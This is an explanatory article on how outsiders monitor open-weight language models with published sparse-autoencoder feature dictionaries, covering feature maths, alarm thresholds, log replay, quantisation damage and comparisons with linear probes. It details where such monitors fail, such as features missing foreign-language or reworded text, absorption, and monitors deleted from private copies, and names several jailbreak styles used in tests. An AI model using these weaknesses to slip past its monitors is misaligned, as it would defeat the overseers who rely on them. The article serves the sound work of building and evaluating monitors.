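# Third-party monitoring of open-weight models with published interpretability feature dictionaries

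## How an outsider monitors a model through a published dictionary

An open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Someone who runs one can read its text and also record the numbers it computes to produce each word. Users of a closed model never get these numbers.

People can't directly interpret the numbers that make up a model's internal state. A feature dictionary is a small neural network, trained for one particular model, that converts those numbers into a short list of active features. Each feature has a strength and usually a short label, such as "legal terms and court case references". Using a dictionary takes far less computing power than training a good one, so a company, regulator or researcher who had no hand in making the model can download both the model and its dictionary and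 monitor the internal state for signs of trouble. Some dictionaries come from the model's developer, as Google's do for Gemma, and others come from third parties. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes dictionaries that Goodfire, an interpretability company, released for two of Meta's models.

### Activations, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a vector of numbers, the activation. Inside a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Both add their result to a running vector instead of replacing it. In a simplified form of the notation that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda use in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024),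 one layer computes

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

This running vector is the residual stream, and most of the monitors in the following sections read it.

Most entries of the vector do not stand for a single thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis of superposition, under which a model represents more concepts than its vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

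A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find those directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the report on Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3, write this as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

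The list $f(x)$ is far longer than $x$, often 16,000 entries or more, and nearly all of its entries are zero on any given token. Each feature has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how strongly it fires, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the number of active features. Some reconstruction error always remains, and a monitor cannot use the features to detect anything in $x$ that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

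The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active, and published dictionaries mostly use one of two rules. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs, gives every feature its own learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \text{ if } z > \theta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For example, suppose a toy activation has three entries, $(1, 2, 0)$, and a feature has encoder row $(0.5, 1, -1)$, bias $-0.2$ and threshold 1.5. The encoder computes $0.5 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 0 - 0.2 = 2.3$, which is above 1.5, so the feature fires with strength 2.3. With the activation $(1, 0.5, 0)$, the result is 0.8, so the feature does not fire.

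The older ReLU rule, which only sets negative values to zero, would have kept the 0.8 as a weak firing. Lowering the bias to $-1.7$ would suppress it, but would also shrink the genuine firing from 2.3 to 0.8. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the separate threshold to remove weak values without shrinking strong ones.

The other rule, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, follows their approach. Under TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the values of the other features. If $k$ is 2 and two other features reach 3.1 and 2.6, our feature at 2.3 is set to zero, although its own sum has not changed. A monitor that needs only twenty features must therefore compute every feature in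 the dictionary to find out which are among the $k$ largest. For this reason Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained their SAE at OpenAI with TopK but replaced TopK with a JumpReLU threshold for monitoring. All features shared that threshold, which they set so that $k$ features were active per token on average.

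A transcoder has the same encoder and the same kind of decoder as an SAE, but it takes the input of a layer's MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. Its features therefore describe steps in the layer's computation, while an SAE's features describe the contents of a state. Google's version, the skip transcoder, adds a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output, leaving the features to represent what a linear map cannot. The reading step in monitoring is the same as for an SAE, and the features seem no harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of a small model, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

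Each dictionary fits one model, one layer and one site within the layer. Google's release has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. An SAE that is given a vector from the wrong site produces meaningless feature strengths.

The labels come last and are the weakest part. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe a feature from samples of text on which it fired. The model then used only that description to predict where the feature would fire on other text, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The labels for the first five features of one early dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the label about legal terms scored 0.19. A more serious problem, which Gao and colleagues point out, is that a broad label can score well and still be wrong. In their example, a feature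 fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" got a high score. Labels are therefore useful for finding candidate features but are poor evidence of what a feature will do on live traffic.

### Building the monitor

Suppose a bank runs an open-weight assistant and wants to know when the assistant helps a customer commit fraud. The bank's engineers first attach a hook, a few lines of code that copy the model's activation at the dictionary's layer and site for every token. They then encode each activation using the multiplication from the worked example. A monitor does not need the decoder, and with a JumpReLU dictionary, only the encoder rows of the chosen features have to run alongside the model, as Mallagundla and Patel (2026) note in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*.

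Choosing those features is the step that takes judgement. The bank could search the labels for words like "scam" or "forgery", which requires no data, but any errors in the labels would affect the selection. It could instead start from examples of bad and harmless responses. Tillman and Mossing averaged each feature's strength over each class, subtracted one average from the other, and kept the features with the largest absolute differences. Keeping about 1,000 of the dictionary's roughly 512,000 features worked well across their tasks. Mallagundla and Patel also tried dividing such differences by the spread within each class, so that a feature whose strength varies erratically in both classes does not rank high by chance.

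A 400-token response gives 400 strengths per feature, but the bank needs one score for the whole response. The usual method is max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest strength anywhere in the response. A feature for forged documents may fire on only three of the 400 tokens, and averaging would make that signal hard to detect. If the bank monitors only one feature, its maximum can serve as the score. If it monitors many, a small classifier trained on the labelled examples combines their maxima into one score.

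The bank then uses reference data to set an alarm threshold, which is separate from the $\theta$ that the dictionary maker learned in training. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it might run the monitor over 10,000 responses that its staff have checked and found harmless, and choose the score that only 100 of them exceed. If the monitor checks the score after each token, the bank should still count false alarms by whole response. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk of such a monitor as the probability that a safe sequence triggers it at any step, so longer responses carry more risk. A monitor with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on each harmless token would flag almost 4% of harmless 400-token responses.

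The false-alarm rate measured on reference data also only estimates the rate a threshold will produce later. In one of the tests in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of activation monitors for AI agents, a threshold with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% produced a rate of 11.4% on new data. The gap can be far larger if the bank's customers start to write in another language or ask about products that did not exist when staff collected the reference set.

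When a score crosses the threshold, the software raises an alert and stores the response for a human reviewer to read. The dictionary shows the reviewer which feature fired, on which word, and what else it has fired on before, which the score alone would not. A reviewer who finds a "forgery" feature active on an article about art history can dismiss the alert in seconds and take the feature off the list.

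### Who has the access, and what replay recovers

Monitoring a model this way requires access to its activations. A company that runs the model on its own machines has that access, as does a hosting provider that runs it for others and can see their traffic. An auditor who has downloaded the checkpoint (the file of weights) can also read the activations, but only on the auditor's own prompts. The auditor can therefore look for hidden behaviour before anyone deploys the model, but can't find out what real users ask it.

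An auditor with logs can also feed the logged text through an identical copy of the weights. This works because these models are causal, meaning the hidden state at token $t$ depends only on the weights and on tokens 1 to $t$. As Mallagundla and Patel explain, the calculation is the same whether the model wrote token $t$ or received it as input. So the auditor joins the logged prompt and response, passes them through the model in one go, and gets the activation at every position. Random sampling doesn't affect the result, since the model doesn't generate the response again. Replay is also faster than generation because the hardware can process all tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking that a host ran the model it claims to run, puts the gain in throughput at three to five times.

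The same calculation can give slightly different results on a chip, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order changes with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeat runs agreed to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work between chips were all the same. Matching results between generation and replay is harder. According to *Vosti* (2026), one widely used engine in a deterministic mode gave identical results however its operators grouped the requests, but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a text and reading it back. This noise is mostly harmless for a feature monitor. If the threshold is 1.5, a change in the fifth decimal won't affect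 whether a feature at 2.3 fires, but it may for a feature at 1.50001. An auditor who relies on near-threshold firings should record the features while the model generates some text, replay the text and count how many change.

Larger errors occur when the replay uses different input or different weights from the original run. Many operators place a system prompt, a block of instructions, before the conversation and often leave it out of the log. Every later hidden state depends on that prompt, so a replay without it produces different activations from the original ones. The same problem occurs when the log omits retrieved documents or tool outputs that were in the model's context.

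Hosts often quantise a model, storing its weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, and this can make a published dictionary fit the model less well. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to various widths and compared each feature of a published Google dictionary before and after, on identical tokens. A feature survived if its strengths still correlated above 0.9 with the originals. At 8 bits 99.1% of active features survived, at 6 bits 51.3%, and at 4 bits 12.4%. The usual quality check, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would have missed this damage. At 7 bits it improved by 5.6%, although 18.7% of the features had degraded. Features that never reach a high strength degraded most. Duan used the simplest rounding scheme, and more careful ones introduce less error, so a good 4-bit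 version may keep more than an eighth of its features. If an auditor replays a 4-bit host's logs through 16-bit weights, the features are clean but describe a state that the host's model was never in. Replaying the logs through the same 4-bit weights reproduces the right state, but the dictionary no longer fits it well.

The host may also have fine-tuned the model on its own data without telling anyone. If so, the replay shows how the public model would process the text, which may have little to do with why the altered model wrote it.

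An auditor can test for some of this. Karvonen and colleagues suggest sending the host prompts at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and checking each returned token against a trusted copy. Across honest set-ups, more than 98% of tokens agree, and their measure of disagreement separates a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Such checks are worthwhile because hosts can differ. In an evaluation that Karvonen and colleagues cite, some companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference in how the model called tools. But the test covers only the auditor's own queries. It does not prove that a log is genuine, because one can replay any text, including text that a person has edited or a different model wrote, and get ordinary activations for it.

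An outsider can monitor a particular deployment of an open-weight model if its operator cooperates or at least keeps records. Private copies cannot be monitored this way, because someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home produces no traffic for a host to watch and no log for an auditor to replay. If the software includes a monitor, that person can delete it.

### Rare events and false alerts

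Even with perfect access, most alerts may be wrong. Say a host serves 1,000,000 responses, of which 0.1% are bad, and its monitor catches 90% of the bad ones with a false-alarm rate of 1%. There are 1,000 bad responses and the monitor flags 900. There are 999,000 harmless ones and it flags 9,990. Of 10,890 alerts, about 8% are right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula, in which $\pi$ is the share of bad responses, $Se$ the share of them that the monitor catches, and $Sp$ the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone:

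$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \, Se}{\pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)}.$$

The same monitor's alerts would be correct about 48% of the time if 1% of responses were bad, and less than 1% of the time if 0.01% were bad. To make half of the alerts correct at the original rate of bad responses, the host would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%.

Published scores tend to obscure this. The most common one, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which does not depend on how rare bad examples are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of cases were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. By calculation, that would fall to 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%. False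 alarms also depended on the kind of harmless traffic, because the detectors flagged harmless cases more often when they resembled attacks. A high AUROC does not guarantee a high catch rate either. One monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of bad cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%.

Whether a monitor is useful when only 8% of its alerts are correct depends on how much a missed error costs compared with a false alarm. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) considers an imagined customer-service system in which a missed error costs 50 dollars and a false alarm 42 cents, and sets the threshold of an SAE-feature monitor to minimise the total cost. At those prices, the 900 catches above would save 45,000 dollars, and the false alarms would cost about 4,200 dollars. If instead a trained analyst needed five minutes per alert, reviewing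 all 10,890 alerts would take about 900 hours. A common remedy is to run a second, slower check on only the flagged responses. If that check kept 90% of the true alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 810 true and about 500 false alerts would remain, which a small team could read.

### The two simpler methods

A feature monitor has to justify itself against cheaper tools, and the cases that follow measure it against two of them. The first is the linear probe. It takes the raw activation, without any dictionary, and computes a weighted sum

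$$p = \text{logistic}(w \cdot x + b),$$

where the logistic function squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ come from labelled examples, by ordinary logistic regression. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and it is no laboratory curiosity: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a team at Google with adding probes to production deployments of its closed Gemini models.

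The probe's formula is nearly the one from the worked example, since a single SAE feature is also a weighted sum of the activation plus a bias. The feature's weights, however, were learned by reconstructing activations in general, not from examples of fraud. On a single token, a probe trained on enough good labels should therefore rank responses at least as well as any one feature, because it could in principle learn the same weights. The dictionary's advantages are that it may need fewer labels, or none, that a reviewer can read its features, and that each feature applies its threshold before max-pooling, which removes much of the background noise that pooling raw activations would keep.

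The other alternative is a classifier that uses only the text, not the activations. It can be a small model trained for moderation or a general language model prompted with the question "does this passage contain violence?" It requires extra computation for each response, but it needs no dictionary or access to weights, and it keeps working when the host changes models.

Tillman and Mossing compared all three approaches on a version of GPT-4o, with tasks that included spotting harassment, violence and false answers. Asking the model was a reasonable baseline. Probes did better given enough labelled data, and max-pooled SAE features did better than probes on raw activations. Where computing time allowed, the best method was a hybrid without an SAE, which put the question to the model and then ran a probe on the resulting activations. These results are moderately encouraging for dictionaries,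 but OpenAI trained this one for its own model and then adapted it to chat, whereas an outsider has to use whatever dictionary the maker has published. Tillman and Mossing also cite earlier comparisons that found little or no benefit from SAE features unless the researchers used max-pooling, so a comparison that pools for only one method can mislead.

For an auditor who works from logs, the text classifier is the harder alternative to beat. Replay starts from the complete text, which the auditor could give to a classifier without downloading anything. The feature monitor is worth using on logs only if the activations contain information that the text does not show, or if the monitor does the same job at a lower price.

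## Harmful-intent detection with Gemma Scope

In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the 2B- and 9B-parameter models and selected layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has separate JumpReLU SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Google trained most of the SAEs on the base models and added a smaller group for the instruction-tuned 9B model. Several of the main comparisons between dictionary features and linear probes used Gemma Scope, not the newer Gemma Scope 2.

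Google DeepMind's own interpretability team ran one of those comparisons, and the dictionaries performed worse. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) describes an attempt to detect users who ask a chat model for help with something harmful. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving people, they should already make some practical task easier.

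### The DeepMind test

The monitor's task was to classify prompts as harmful or harmless using the residual stream at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned 9B model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, text meant to stop a model from refusing, to some of the harmful requests. They also put alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it, so that a monitor could not succeed by reacting to alarming words.

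The team trained on 4,046 prompts and held back 1,014 similar ones for testing. They also ran an out-of-distribution test on 3,850 prompts with different sources, jailbreaks and innocent tasks. This second test is closer to real use of a monitor, because users will write kinds of prompts that the training set doesn't include.

| | Training and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
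| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role-play, a "cocky genius" persona, a suffix found by automated search | "Evil confidant", a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Innocent tasks around alarming text | Count the words, ignore one numbered instruction | Repeat the text in capitals, list synonyms |

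The team expected the dictionary to do better on the second test because a probe restricted to a handful of its features has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every entry of the activation. If those features match real concepts such as danger or violence, the restricted probe should carry over to new jailbreaks.

Instead, the linear probe did best, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and the ordinary test, and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on the ordinary test, but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution test. The linear probe's scores were so close to perfect that the SAE probes could not have beaten it meaningfully, but they could have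 matched it.

Max-pooling, which had helped SAE features in Tillman and Mossing's work, made little difference here. Using only the activation at the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suggest that by this point the model has already combined its information about the prompt into one activation.

The dictionary may have trailed the linear probe partly because of its training data. Google had trained the original SAEs on the chat model, but with pretraining documents formatted as user prompts and no replies from the model, so features specific to chat might have been missing. The team tried training new SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on a smaller amount. Both methods helped about equally, so the team recommends fine-tuning, which needs less data. They also tried resetting some features to random values, in case the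 old ones could no longer adapt, and adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data. Neither change had a clear effect. Training on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. To get that improvement, an outsider has to train the dictionary further, which is work that publishing it was supposed to save.

Part of the remaining gap comes from information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$ performed only about 0.002 worse on the ordinary test, but 0.048 worse on the out-of-distribution test. With a fine-tuned SAE, the out-of-distribution drop was still 0.039. So the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. A buyer who tests a dictionary only on familiar data would not notice the drop.

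The dictionary did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this and similar formatting differences before training the probes they reported. Removing them favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned these differences and done worse on new data.

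Smith and colleagues were not certain why the SAE probes generalised badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would represent it poorly. Or it may be such a combination, but one that these SAEs failed to learn. The researchers suspect both explanations are partly right, and point out that either way the linear probe found a usable direction that the dictionary did not. They also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

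After this and similar results elsewhere, the team shifted, at least for a time, from fundamental SAE research to questions such as how two versions of a model differ. They still expected to use SAEs to investigate puzzling model behaviour, but thought the field had put too much effort into them. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, later explained that the harmful-intent test was only one reason for the shift. The others were failures on other tasks, known defects in the features, and the small number of convincing successes after so much work.

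Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the test had shown, arguing that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not make a sparse probe generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, which has little to do with the quality of SAEs. He would have preferred a test in which people use the labels to decide which features a classifier may rely on. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, this counts against SAEs whatever the explanation. Nanda's point matters more to someone choosing a monitor, but Marks's objection is a good reason not to conclude that the features are meaningless.

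### Scarce data, bad labels and shifted inputs

Any single task may be a bad match for a method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification datasets, ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma Scope with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments with Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between classes, as Tillman and Mossing did, but read them only at the last token of the text. They then trained a logistic regression on those features.

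With so many SAEs to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baseline on any given dataset by luck. To avoid counting lucky wins, the researchers simulated a practitioner who can't see the test answers and uses validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. The practitioner first chose from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on raw activations and a small neural network, then chose again with SAE probes added to the options. The researchers measured how well each choice did on the test data.

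With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little in this easy setting, so they made the conditions worse in ways that they thought would favour a dictionary:

- They cut the training set, at the extreme to two examples.
- They made one class rare, down to 5% of the examples.
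- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested on altered inputs, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

The SAE probes had no advantage on average at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. The validation data no longer resembled the test data when labels were flipped or inputs were altered, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with flipped labels and often worse on altered inputs. Eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 improved slightly over time, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than findings some of the same researchers had posted a few months earlier.

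These results weaken the argument that a dictionary helps outsiders who have few labelled examples. On average across these tasks, a plain probe trained on the same examples did at least as well. The comparison does not cover outsiders with no labelled examples, who cannot train a probe and must rely on the feature labels.

The altered inputs also showed how a feature can fail. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature fired most strongly in English and did not fire on the French at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it depended on the language.

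Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a test close to the one Marks wanted. They asked OpenAI's o1 to rank the eight best features for a task by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the ones that looked accidental. On two of the three tasks, this raised the AUROC on altered inputs by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were small compared with the original drop, and they concluded that the main problem was that relevant features stopped working on new inputs.

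The dictionary's most favourable result involved faulty labels. In a well-known set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote much better than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right. The SAE was trained without the labels, so the feature couldn't pick up their errors. This might be useful to a company whose staff labelled its training data inconsistently.

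### A positive result and its baseline

Around the same time, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same dictionaries. They tested the detection of jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages, which is close to what a monitor has to do. They summed each feature's strength over all the tokens of a text, replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these values for all the features.

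Each method's F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the method finds. On toxic text, the full set of SAE features scored 0.85 to 0.90 and a linear probe on raw activations scored 0.80 to 0.85. A classifier trained on English and tested on another language scored 15–20% lower than one trained on that language. The full feature set had the best peak scores, but a short list of features chosen by mean difference had a higher average score and varied less.

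The choice of baseline explains at least part of the disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE classifier information from every token but gave the linear probe information from only the last token. If an insult comes early in a long message, the SAE classifier receives information from those tokens directly, while the probe can detect the insult only if the model has carried that information forward to the last token.

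Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much such a difference can matter. On 60 of their datasets they counted how often the SAE probe beat the best ordinary method. When both sides used only the last token, it won 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probe could take each feature's maximum over the whole text while the baselines kept to the last token, it won 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary side a probe that reads all the tokens as well. This attention probe learns two vectors, $q$ to decide which tokens matter and $v$ to score them:

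$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and the weights $a_t$ add up to 1. When this probe was available and each method could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of its apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

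This does not entirely settle the matter, because the two groups also used the features differently. Gallifant and colleagues kept all of them, at least 16,000 per dictionary, while Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that this choice matters for multilingual toxicity, where the signal may be spread over many features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the conversion to ones and zeros and found no significant benefit. Neither group ran the fair comparison, which would test the full feature set against an attention probe on these safety tasks.

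Gallifant and colleagues also tested whether a small model can help monitor a larger one. They gave questions to the instruction-tuned 9B model and had GPT-4o-mini mark its answers right or wrong. Then they ran the same questions through the 2B model and trained a classifier on its SAE features to predict whether the 9B model would answer correctly. The 2B model's features predicted this about as well as the 9B model's own, and sometimes better. F1 was above 0.8 when the prompt included the right background passage, and fell by about 20% when the researchers removed or swapped that passage.

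A third party without access to the larger model's activations might find this method useful, since it needs only the text of the question and a small model. But because it predicts the larger model's performance from the question rather than from that model's internal state, it is an alternative to ordinary text classifiers, and the comparison included only one of these, a simple word-count method. Predicting wrong answers to factual questions is also much easier than predicting, for example, that a model will hide something from its user.

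### Why a well-labelled feature misses cases

A feature's label is based on text that made the feature fire, so a feature labeled "forged documents" can still fail to fire on a large share of forged documents. A monitor using the feature would miss that share, and the label does not indicate how large it is.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to the text that already activates it. To estimate it, they collect 15 passages on which a feature fires, ask a language model to write ten similar passages, and count how many of the new ones activate the feature. One of their features fires on the word "watermelon" in passages about expensive watermelons and pregnancy cravings. The language model might then write about a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating contest. If the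 feature fires on seven of the ten new passages, its estimated sensitivity is 0.7.

They applied this to the largest Gemma Scope dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has about a million features. Of the features they could test, 1,347 had labels that predicted their firing very well. Most of these were also sensitive, but 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

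At that rate, a bank that picked 20 well-labelled features for its monitor would on average get about one that misses at least half of what its label describes. The rate may be higher for the features a bank would want. Tian and colleagues had to exclude any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features for unusual misconduct are likely to be rare.

The harm from low sensitivity depends on whether a feature's misses are scattered or concentrated on particular wordings. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 has a 20% chance of catching a response that mentions its subject once. If the response mentions it three times and the mentions are independent, the chance rises to $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. Real mentions are not independent, because a user who phrases something unusually will probably do so again, and some users write the whole message in French. Max-pooling can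 make up for scattered misses, but not for wording that never activates the feature.

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity declines as the number of features in a dictionary grows, although bigger dictionaries have lower reconstruction error and more interpretable features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) is about another cause of low sensitivity, the limit of $k$ active features per token in TopK dictionaries.

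Feature absorption is another cause of low sensitivity. It arises because an SAE's training penalty is lower when one feature can represent what would otherwise take two. Tian and colleagues give the example of a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. In a toy activation whose first entry stands for mathematics and second for algebra, a text on geometry gives $(1, 0)$ and a text on algebra gives $(1, 1)$, since algebra is also mathematics.

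A tidy dictionary would have one feature for each entry, and the algebra text would activate both. But the SAE can save a feature. It can give the algebra feature the decoder direction $(1, 1)$, so that this feature reproduces the whole activation alone, and give the mathematics feature the encoder row $(1, -1)$. The strength of the mathematics feature is then

$$\text{geometry: } 1 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 0 = 1, \qquad \text{algebra: } 1 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1 = 0.$$

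The reconstruction is exact for both texts, and each text now needs only one active feature. But the mathematics feature no longer fires on algebra. Its label still looks right, because everything that activates it is mathematics. A linear probe with the weights $(1, 0)$ would give both texts a score of 1. The activation still contains the information, but because of how it is divided into features, someone who reads only the mathematics feature misses it.

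A feature labelled "fraud" could fail in the same way, not activating on fake invoices because a more specific feature activates instead. The bank can fix this by adding the specific feature to its list, if it knows the feature exists. Labelled examples of fake invoices would reveal it, but the bank could also use those examples to train a probe. Smith and colleagues named absorption among the defects that made them pessimistic, though they thought Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, had substantially reduced it.

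### Finding concepts and tracking them

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) draw on this record to recommend using dictionaries to find concepts nobody has thought of, and other tools to act on known ones. The tasks on which SAEs lost all began with a concept the researchers had already chosen, such as harmful intent. SAEs did well when the task was to find concepts, such as what the popular headlines in a collection have in common. The same group repeated the argument at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, listing auditing and safety among the uses.

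The bank would use both tools in turn. Its staff run the dictionary over a few hundred responses that led to customer complaints and look for features that fire unusually often. If one of these features responds to fake invoices, which nobody had considered, the staff collect examples of fake invoices and train a linear probe on them. They then use the probe to monitor live traffic, and return to the dictionary when the next unexplained batch of complaints arrives.

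The rule fits the evidence on known concepts well. The evidence that dictionaries are good at discovery is weaker, partly because fewer people have compared them with simple alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison for finding faults in datasets. They had used an SAE feature to discover that the machine-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop, unlike the human ones. They then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion without a dictionary.

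A dictionary can also reveal only the concepts it contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features and trained four types of SAE on them. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the activations. SAEs may recover more from real activations, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. An auditor who searches a dictionary and finds nothing suspicious has therefore learned little.

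In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire raised a more basic challenge, arguing that individual neurons are far more readable than most researchers had believed. A neuron is a unit in a layer's MLP, so it comes with the model. From preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. If that holds up, an outsider could look for unknown concepts without depending on a dictionary maker. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Some people were euphoric, while some interpretability researchers found the work merely fine. Mowshowitz considers it an important result that some people oversold.

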